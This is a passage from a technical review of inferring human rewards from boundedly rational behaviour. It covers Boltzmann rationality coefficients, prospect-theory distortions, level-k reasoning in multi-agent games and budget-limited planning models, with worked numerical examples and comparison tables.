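Overestimating the coefficient did more damage than underestimating it. Suppose two options are worth 2 and 1 to a woman, and she picks the worse one by mistake. The observer compares her true reward with a version in which the two values are swapped. At a coefficient of 1, the mistake favours the swapped version by 2.7 to 1. At 10 the odds are 22,000 to 1, and the observer may need several correct choices to recover. At 0.1 they are only 1.1 to 1. A low estimate makes the observer learn more slowly, but even if she never makes a mistake, her true reward remains among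 the best explanations.

Ghosal and colleagues then tested people with biases that the Boltzmann formula cannot represent, modelled with Chan and colleagues' altered Bellman equations. Estimating a Boltzmann coefficient improved the results for short-sighted people but not for optimists or pessimists. Even for short-sighted people, an observer who knew the true bias often did far better. When γ was as low as 0.1, the Boltzmann model could closely imitate the person's behaviour with many different rewards, so a good fit again did not show that the inferred reward was correct.

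The best kind of feedback also depended on how carefully people chose. A demonstration is in effect a choice among all possible routes, so it reveals a lot about the reward when the person chooses carefully. Careless people often pick routes that reveal little about it. Comparisons were more informative for them, because the observer could select two routes that would distinguish between the candidate rewards.

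Ghosal and colleagues had seven people each give five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards, using slippery controls to make the demonstrations difficult. Estimating the coefficient helped with demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, where people were already close to optimal. It helped most when the observer could choose which kind of feedback to ask for. The study shows that one coefficient may not suit all feedback, but it doesn't show how large the differences usually are, because it had only seven participants and its controls were designed to cause errors.

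Checking whether a person makes the same mistake in demonstrations and comparisons could also help locate its source. Someone who compares two finished routes doesn't have to search for them, but she still weighs their gains and losses in her usual way. If she demonstrates badly but compares well, unfinished planning or awkward controls are the likelier causes. If she makes the same odd trade-off in both, distorted evaluation is more likely.

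### People who are still learning

All the human models so far keep the person's policy fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) questions this assumption. Suppose the cyclist has just moved to the town. In her first week she takes the river road on four evenings out of five, because a colleague showed her that way. Then she discovers the direct road is shorter and takes it every evening of the second week.

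A Boltzmann observer with θ = 1 who sees only the first week infers that the river road is worth 1.39 more to her than the direct one, which gets her preference backwards. One who pools both weeks infers that the direct road is worth 0.41 more, and so mistakes the change in her knowledge for near indifference. An observer who knows that she was learning would rely mostly on the second week.

Hong and colleagues simulated inexperienced people in Lunar Lander by stopping a learning algorithm before it had mastered the game. As with the other biases, the error in the inferred reward stayed small when the behaviour was close to the assumed model. But each simulated player had stopped learning before the recording began, so the result does not apply to newcomers who are still learning while they are recorded.

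### Which mistakes reverse a preference

Overlooking a distorted value function causes different errors in the inferred reward than overlooking a short horizon. If the value function is increasing and the reference point is fixed, a person prefers the better of two certain outcomes, so an observer that ignores the distortion will rank those outcomes correctly but misjudge the trade-offs between them. For example, if a loss-averse woman refuses a coin toss that wins 200 dollars or loses 100, the observer may overestimate how bad the loss is for her, but it still infers that she would rather win than lose.

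Probability weighting can change even this order if one outcome is always uncertain. Suppose the observer does not know how much a woman with the median CPT parameters values two prizes. One is a certain 100 dollars, which she values at 57.5, and the other is a 95 percent chance of 110 dollars. She gives the chance a weight of only 0.79, so she values the gamble at 49.6. An observer who divides this by the true probability concludes that 110 dollars is worth 52.3 to her, less than 100 dollars, and would give her the smaller prize.

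A mistake about how far ahead a person plans can reverse the inferred order of her preferences, even when the outcomes are certain. If the observer assumes too much foresight, it concludes that the woman in the maze prefers exit A to exit B, when she chose A because she can't see as far as B. If it assumes too little and sees her walk past A towards a distant B, it assumes that B played no part in her choice and may infer that she dislikes A.

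| Mistake in the human model | When it does no harm or only rescales | When it can reverse a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rationality coefficient | Many choices, rewards of any size allowed | Few choices, coefficient too high |
| Value distortion ignored | One size of reward at stake | Several small rewards against a large one, or gains against losses |
| Probability weighting ignored | All outcomes certain | One outcome always uncertain |
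| Too much foresight assumed | Everything she wants lies within her horizon | The outcome she prefers lies beyond it |
| Too little foresight assumed | The best outcome is close | She passes something good to reach something better |

An assistant that has overlooked a value distortion can still safely offer the woman whichever of two certain outcomes it thinks she prefers. It should be careful mainly when it has to trade one thing for another on her behalf. If it has misjudged her planning depth, it may be wrong even about which of the two outcomes she prefers, so it would do better to show her both and let her choose.

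## Combining reward distortion with an inferred computation budget

An assistant that cannot ask a person what she prefers needs a model in which she can both misjudge gambles and fail to consider outcomes beyond her planning horizon. The closest published model is in *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* by Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020), who study two people who have to get past each other. They combine cumulative prospect theory (CPT) with limited reasoning about the other person, and infer the rewards, the probability distortion and the depth of reasoning from the same behaviour.

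### Two players leaving a room

A Markov game is a Markov decision process with several players, where each player's reward depends on everyone's actions. In Tian and colleagues' game, two players cross a small grid with obstacles, each trying to leave through their own door without a collision. They move at the same time, so each has to predict the other's move. Every pair of moves has a fixed result, so the only randomness a player faces comes from the other player's choice.

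The players reason in levels. A level-0 player gives way to whatever move the other is about to make. A level-1 player assumes the other is at level 0, and a level-2 player assumes the other is at level 1. Tian and colleagues stop at level 2 because psychological studies suggest that most people go no further.

At levels 1 and 2, a player finds the value of every state by repeating

$$V_{m+1}(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{a'} \rho(a')\; u\big(R(s,a,a') + \tilde\gamma\, V_m(s')\big)$$

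until the values stop changing, and then chooses by the Boltzmann formula. Here a′ is the other player's move, ρ(a′) is the decision weight of its predicted probability, s′ is the next state, and u(x) = x^α is the CPT value function for gains. The tilde distinguishes the discount factor from γ, the parameter of the weighting function. All rewards are positive and the reference point is zero, so the players never face a loss and loss aversion plays no part.

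The level limits only how far a player reasons about the other player. Even a level-1 player plans their own route all the way to the door. The model therefore covers one kind of limited computation but not a short planning horizon.

Probability weighting affects the two levels in opposite ways. The simulated players have γ = 0.5, which turns a 90 percent chance of the better outcome into a weight of 0.59 and a 10 percent chance into 0.20. A level-1 player who thinks the other has a 90 percent chance of giving way acts as if it were 59 percent, so she becomes more careful. A level-2 player who expects a pushy opponent may put the chance at 10 percent but act as if it were 20 percent, which makes her bolder.

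Tian and colleagues saw this pattern in 100 simulated games for each pairing of levels. With CPT, pairs of level-1 players got out safely more often, while pairs with at least one level-2 player did so less often. A careful level-1 player who distorts probabilities could therefore look like a level-2 player who does not, so an observer who ignores the distortion may infer the wrong level.

### Why the rewards have to be at least one

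Repeating the formula works only if the values converge, and Tian and colleagues prove that they do if every reward is at least 1. This condition limits the slope of the value function. With α = 0.7, the slope of x^0.7 is at most 0.7 when x is 1 or more. If two guesses at the value of a state differ by 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, they differ by at most 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 = 6.3 after one round and 4.0 after two. As x falls from 1 to 0, the slope grows without limit, so the guesses are no longer guaranteed to move closer together.

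To fit the model, an observer also needs to know how the values respond to small changes in the rewards. Tian and colleagues compute these gradients by a similar repetition, which needs a stricter condition:

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{R_{\min}^{\,2-\alpha}}\;\alpha\,\tilde\gamma < 1$$

In the experiment, the smallest reward is 1 and α is 0.7. With a discount factor of 0.9, the largest reward would have to be below 1.59. A collision would be worth 1 and the best square less than 1.59, so the rewards could hardly represent a person who cares much more about one outcome than another. Larger rewards allow a wider range. If the smallest reward is 10, the largest can be almost 32.

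### Inferring the rewards, the weighting and the level

The observer sees the moves of both players but not their levels, and starts by treating the levels as equally likely. After each move, Bayes' theorem updates the probability of each level. For example, if a level-1 player would advance with a probability of 0.8 and a level-2 player with 0.4, one advance raises the probability of level 1 from 0.50 to 0.67 and a second raises it to 0.80. The whole method repeats five steps:

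1. Guess both players' rewards and weighting parameters.
2. Compute the level-1 policies from the level-0 rule, and the level-2 policies from the level-1 policies.
3. Go through each recorded game and update the probability of each player's level after every move.
4. Average the probability of the recorded moves over the levels, and work out how it changes with each reward and weighting parameter.
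5. Adjust the parameters to make the record more probable.

The average in step 4 has the same form as the sum over budgets in Jacob and colleagues' latent inference budget model (L-IBM). But a player keeps the same level throughout a game, whereas an L-IBM agent draws a new budget for every choice.

Tian and colleagues tested the method on 100 games between simulated players with mixed reasoning levels and random starting positions. For each player, the method had to infer 25 navigation rewards and one weighting parameter. It identified the reasoning level in 86 percent of cases for one player and 92 percent for the other, compared with 50 percent for guessing between two levels. The inferred rewards had an average Pearson correlation of 0.879 with the true ones, compared with 0.538 for a maximum-entropy method without CPT or reasoning levels.

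The test was easier than inference from real behaviour would be. The simulated players followed exactly the model that the observer assumed, and the observer knew the level-0 rule. The curvature α was also fixed at its true value of 0.7. Outside a simulation, nobody would know how much of the curvature comes from the distortion and how much from the reward.

The comparison also doesn't show which part of the model helped. The maximum-entropy method lacked both the distortion and the levels, and it treated each player as a follower who knew the other's whole path in advance. To measure how much each part contributed, Tian and colleagues would have had to test one version with levels but no CPT and another with CPT but no levels.

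### Reasoning levels in real traffic

*Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021), a later study, provides part of that comparison. It keeps the levels, drops CPT and uses recordings of real drivers. In each recording, one driver had to merge into a lane where another was already driving. The study fitted the rewards to 30 merges, then tested them by simulating 15 others and checking whether each driver yielded as in the recording.

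| Assumption about the drivers | Yielding decisions reproduced | Average distance from the real paths |
|---|---|---|
| Each driver has an unknown level | 0.93 | 10.86 |
| Every driver reasons one level deep | 0.73 | 17.38 |
| One driver leads and the other follows | 0.60 | 24.02 |

The table covers 15 merges with two drivers each, so its shares correspond to about 28, 22 and 18 of 30 decisions. The sample is small, but the first two methods in the table use the same reward features and differ mainly in whether they infer the level. Comparing them therefore gives more direct evidence than the simulated game that inferring the level helps.

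The assumption about levels also changed the inferred preferences. When the method inferred the levels, the driver who had the right of way seemed to care mostly about progress and comfort, while the merging driver balanced both against safety. When it assumed one level for everyone, both drivers seemed to care mostly about safety and comfort. The first result fits the common experience that drivers with the right of way rely on others to avoid a crash, but it can't be checked because these drivers' true preferences weren't recorded.

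The researchers noticed that drivers sometimes seemed to compete for an advantage in the first moments of a merge. A constant level can't represent this competition, but the changing budget in L-IBM could.

### An L-IBM with CPT

An L-IBM can include CPT if each unit of budget allows one round of planning in which the person evaluates gambles as CPT describes. The model below is derived from published parts, but the model itself appears to be unpublished and untested on data.

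The person starts with a value of zero for every state, V₀(s) = 0. With each unit of budget, she updates all her values once:

$$Q_b(s,a) = \mathrm{CPT}\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \tilde\gamma\, V_{b-1}(s')\,\big], \qquad V_b(s) = \max_a Q_b(s,a)$$

For each action, she lists the states that might follow and adds the reward for reaching each one to the value she has worked out for it so far. She then evaluates these totals using CPT. When her budget runs out, she applies the Boltzmann formula to the values Q_b, so with a budget of zero she chooses at random.

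As in the original L-IBM, the observer averages the action probabilities over the decision-maker's possible budgets, weighted by how likely each budget is. The observer then searches for the reward, the CPT parameters, θ and the budget distribution that make the recorded actions most probable.

L-IBM is efficient only with an anytime algorithm, and this planner is one. Its inference state is the table of values V_b, and it computes each table from the previous one alone. Every round takes the same number of operations because the person goes through the same states, actions and outcomes each time. Sorting the outcomes for the decision weights adds some work, but the amount doesn't grow with b. The Boltzmann formula can turn any of the tables into an action, so one run of B rounds gives the observer the action probabilities for every budget up to B.

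V_b(s) depends only on the states a person could reach from s within b steps, so her choice is the same as if she had searched b steps ahead from s. The model can therefore describe her choice even though she would not really update every state in a town before choosing a road.

The model also doesn't need Tian and colleagues' convergence conditions. They need those conditions to prove that the values eventually stop changing, because their players repeat the update until that happens. A person with a budget of five stops after five updates, and five updates of finite rewards always give finite values. The rewards can therefore be smaller than 1, or negative, and the model can include loss aversion. If the updates continued without end, losses would make convergence hard to guarantee. At a loss of 1, the slope of the median value function is 2.25 × 0.88 = 1.98, so a difference between two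 guesses could grow with each update.

The value function still has an infinite slope at zero, and zero is a common total in a model where the values start at zero and many steps bring no reward. An observer who fits the parameters by following gradients would need to smooth the curve there, as Ratliff and Mazumdar did with their small constant ε.

In the model as written, a person's distortion does not depend on her budget. But if people overweight small chances because they imagine too few outcomes, the distortion should shrink as the budget grows. The observer could allow for this by giving each budget its own weighting parameter, but this would add many more unknowns.

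### Three places for the distortion

The update applies CPT at every backup, that is, each time the person passes a value back from a later state to an earlier one. Other researchers apply it elsewhere. Where it is applied would make no difference for someone who averages rewards in the ordinary way, but it matters for CPT because, as *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (2021) points out, adding a fixed amount to every outcome does not usually raise the CPT value by that amount.

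The simplest choice is to distort the reward at each step. Chan and colleagues simulate people with prospect-type rewards by replacing each reward r with f(r) and then adding up the distorted rewards as a perfect planner would.

A second option is to distort the final value once. In the planning model of Kwon and colleagues, a person computes the values of later states with ordinary averages and applies CPT only when she chooses. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) does the same for repeated games, where a learning algorithm estimates the payoffs and the prospect-theory transformation is applied only at the decision. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024) also distorts once, but applies CPT to the total reward of an episode.

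Tian and colleagues apply the distortion at every backup. Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues call this the nested formulation in *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025). They note that earlier algorithms for it converge only under extra conditions, such as a guarantee that the process ends.

Two choices without risk are enough to distinguish the three. The table gives the values of both options with the median parameters and no discounting.

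| Choice | Each step's reward distorted | Final value distorted once | Distorted at every backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dollars at the next step, or 50 then and 50 a step later | 57.5 or 62.5 | 57.5 or 57.5 | 57.5 or 47.9 |
| 100 dollars at the next step, or 130 a step later | 57.5 or 72.5 | 57.5 or 72.5 | 57.5 or 43.4 |

The three people in the first row have the same parameters and the same true reward, but one prefers two payments, another has no preference, and the third prefers a single payment.

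### How the distortion compounds

The low values in the last column arise because the value function acts on numbers that it has already shrunk. A certain 100 dollars at the next step is worth 57.5. If the money is one step further away, the second backup applies the value function to 57.5 instead of 100:

$$100 \;\rightarrow\; 100^{0.88} = 57.5 \;\rightarrow\; 57.5^{0.88} = 35.4$$

After ten backups, only 3.6 is left. The person has no discount factor, and her budget is large enough for her to see the money, yet she behaves as if she were short-sighted. In the second row of the table, she takes 100 dollars at the next step over a certain 130 a step later. In the four-agent example, accepting the distant 130 indicated a budget of two, so an observer who applied that test to her would conclude that her budget was one.

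The woman whose distortion compounds will wait for a large enough prize, unlike someone with a short horizon. She prefers the distant prize to the near 100 dollars once it reaches 188. An impatient person would also wait for a large enough prize, but the amount they require would be proportional to the near prize. If they want 188 dollars to give up 100, they want 18.80 to give up 10, whereas she wants only 13.70.

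The difference is even clearer for losses, which count for more in this model the further away they are. A guaranteed loss of 100 dollars counts as −129.5 at the next step and as −162.5 a step later, because the second backup multiplies it by the loss-aversion coefficient again. By contrast, an impatient person cares less about a more distant loss, and a person with a short horizon ignores one that is far enough away.

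The compounding is hard to accept as a description of people because it makes their choices depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose a woman can have 50 dollars at the next step or 100 dollars a step later. In dollars, the values are 31.3 and 35.4, so she waits. In cents, the sums are 5,000 and 10,000 and their values are about 1,799 and 1,252, so she takes the smaller sum. When the distortion applies only once, changing the unit multiplies both values by the same factor and her choice stays the same. Whether rewards meet Tian and colleagues' condition of being at least 1 also depends on the unit.

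There is a simple repair. After each update, the person can convert the value of her best action back into money before she passes it on:

$$V_b(s) = v^{-1}\big(\max_a Q_b(s,a)\big)$$

where v⁻¹ undoes the value function. The result is the cash equivalent of her best action. A certain 100 dollars now remains 100 after any number of backups, and its value when she chooses is 57.5 at any distance within her budget. In the table, the last column would then match the one beside it. The anytime property still holds, because the conversion needs only the current table.

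The repair does not stop probability weighting from compounding. If a prize requires winning two coin tosses, the chance of getting it is 25 percent. Someone who weights that overall probability once treats it as 0.29, while someone who weights each toss as she works backwards treats it as 0.42 × 0.42 = 0.18. Before fitting the model, the observer has to settle the psychological question of whether people treat a gamble in stages as one gamble or several.

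### Plans that a person does not keep

Applying the distortion only once avoids the compounding, but the modelled people then make plans they later abandon. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) calls a policy time consistent if the rest of the policy is still optimal at every stage, whatever has happened so far.

Suppose a woman holds a ticket that gives her a 25 percent chance of entering a room where she can take either a guaranteed 100 dollars or an 80 percent chance of 130 dollars. Before the draw, she compares whole plans. Taking the 100 dollars gives her a 25 percent chance of it, worth 0.29 × 57.5 = 16.7. Taking the gamble gives her a 20 percent chance of 130 dollars, worth 0.26 × 72.5 = 18.9, so she plans to gamble. If her ticket wins, she has learned nothing new about the gamble, but the guaranteed 100 dollars is now worth 57.5 to her and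 the gamble 44.0, so she takes the 100 dollars.

The value function is the same before and after the draw, so probability weighting alone causes the switch. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) also attributes the inconsistency of CPT to the distortion of probabilities. According to *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024), reapplying one fixed risk measure to the remaining payoff in each period can also lead to inconsistent evaluations, so the problem is not confined to CPT.

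The method of Kwon and colleagues produces a related mistake. Suppose the woman can take 102 dollars at once or enter the same room for certain. She plans with ordinary averages, so she expects to choose the gamble in the room, values the room at 104 dollars, and enters. Once inside, she chooses according to CPT and takes the 100 dollars, which is 2 dollars less than she could have taken at the start.

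An observer using this approach must therefore specify what the person expects her future self to do. As with hyperbolic discounting, she may be naive, sophisticated or resolute about the switch, and the same reward leads to different behaviour in each case.

Applying CPT to the total of all rewards raises a further problem for an L-IBM. Lepel and Barakat explain that the CPT value of a total has no Bellman equation, so the planner cannot compute it one step at a time from the values of later states. The best policy may have to be random, and it may depend on how much the person has already collected. Someone who is 100 dollars up can lose 50 and still be above her reference point, while someone who has just started would count the same 50 as a loss. The observer would have to track every total the person might have reached, and the number of totals grows with the depth of the search. Separate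 runs for each budget could then take as little computation as one long run.

Distorting at every backup avoids these difficulties, with or without the conversion to money. The woman with the ticket then values the room by the choice she will actually make there. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) gives time consistency as a main reason for using nested risk measures. It adds that nested measures have an equation for planning backwards, which most risk measures lack when applied to the total cost.

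This guarantee assumes that the person plans to the end. If she has a budget of two steps and replans after each one, she sees one step further each time and may change her mind because of what she sees. She can therefore abandon a plan because of limited search as well as distorted probabilities. The observer can tell these causes apart by checking whether she could see a new outcome when she changed her plan that she couldn't see when she made it. The woman with the ticket could see every outcome from the start, so a larger budget would not have made her stick to her plan.

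For an L-IBM, the version that converts values back into money at every backup seems the best starting point. It keeps the anytime property, doesn't depend on the unit, and keeps the effects of curvature separate from those of a short horizon.

### What data a joint model needs

If every action has a certain result, the weighting parameters drop out of the likelihood, so no number of choices will reveal them. The records must include chance outcomes with probabilities well above and well below one third, because the median weighting function leaves probabilities near that point unchanged. The options should also be close in expected reward, because when one is far better, even a person with distorted probabilities usually picks it. Kwon and colleagues found that this closeness mattered most in whether people chose the worse option. To estimate loss aversion, the observer also needs choices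 between gains and losses, and some idea of the person's reference point.

Good outcomes must also be harder to find in some records than in others. If every outcome lies within two steps, a person with a budget of two behaves the same as a person with a budget of ten. Jacob and colleagues' maze illustration is a good pattern to follow, because the route to the preferred star becomes harder to find without getting longer. If the star also took longer to reach, the observer could mistake limited search for impatience.

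The observer has to infer 25 parameters in addition to the rewards. CPT has five, the Boltzmann formula has one, and a free distribution over budgets from 1 to 20 has 19. If the person's search has the same chance of stopping after every step, a simpler budget distribution with one parameter can replace the 19.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the amount of data needed grows. Suppose the observer knows everything about a woman except her weighting parameter γ. Her other CPT parameters are at their medians, and θ = 0.1. She chooses repeatedly between a certain 100 dollars and an 80 percent chance of 130 dollars. The table shows how many choices the observer needs, on average, before her true γ of 0.61 becomes twenty times as probable as the alternative.

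| What the observer wants to distinguish | Choices needed |
|---|---|
| γ = 0.61 from no weighting, gamble always in view | 15 |
| γ = 0.61 from γ = 0.70, gamble always in view | 137 |
| γ = 0.61 from no weighting, gamble in view half the time | 41 |

In the last row, the gamble is two steps away and her budget is one step on half the occasions. On those occasions she sees only the 100 dollars and takes it almost every time, so the observer learns little from these choices about how she weights probabilities. The observer in this example knows how often her budget is one step, but 41 choices would not be enough if the observer had to infer both her budgets and her rewards from the same record.

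The observer can make the inference easier by estimating the distortion and the budget separately. The first step is to estimate the distortion from gambles one step away, played for known sums and with plenty of time, so that her budget hardly matters. The observer then estimates the budget from guaranteed rewards at different depths, where probability weighting doesn't matter, before trying to infer an unknown reward. This works only if she distorts gambles and searches in the same way in all three settings.

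Results on planning depth alone suggest that a full joint fit would be unstable. Kim and colleagues tested whether their method could recover known differences in how people adjust their depth near a vehicle. When they held the policies fixed and simulated as many episodes as each participant had played, the recovered ranking of participants had a correlation of 0.90 with the true one. But the same measure was only weakly reproducible when they retrained the whole highway model from different random starting points. Most of the instability therefore seems to come from learning the reward and the policies along with the depth, and a joint model with CPT would also have to learn the distortion.
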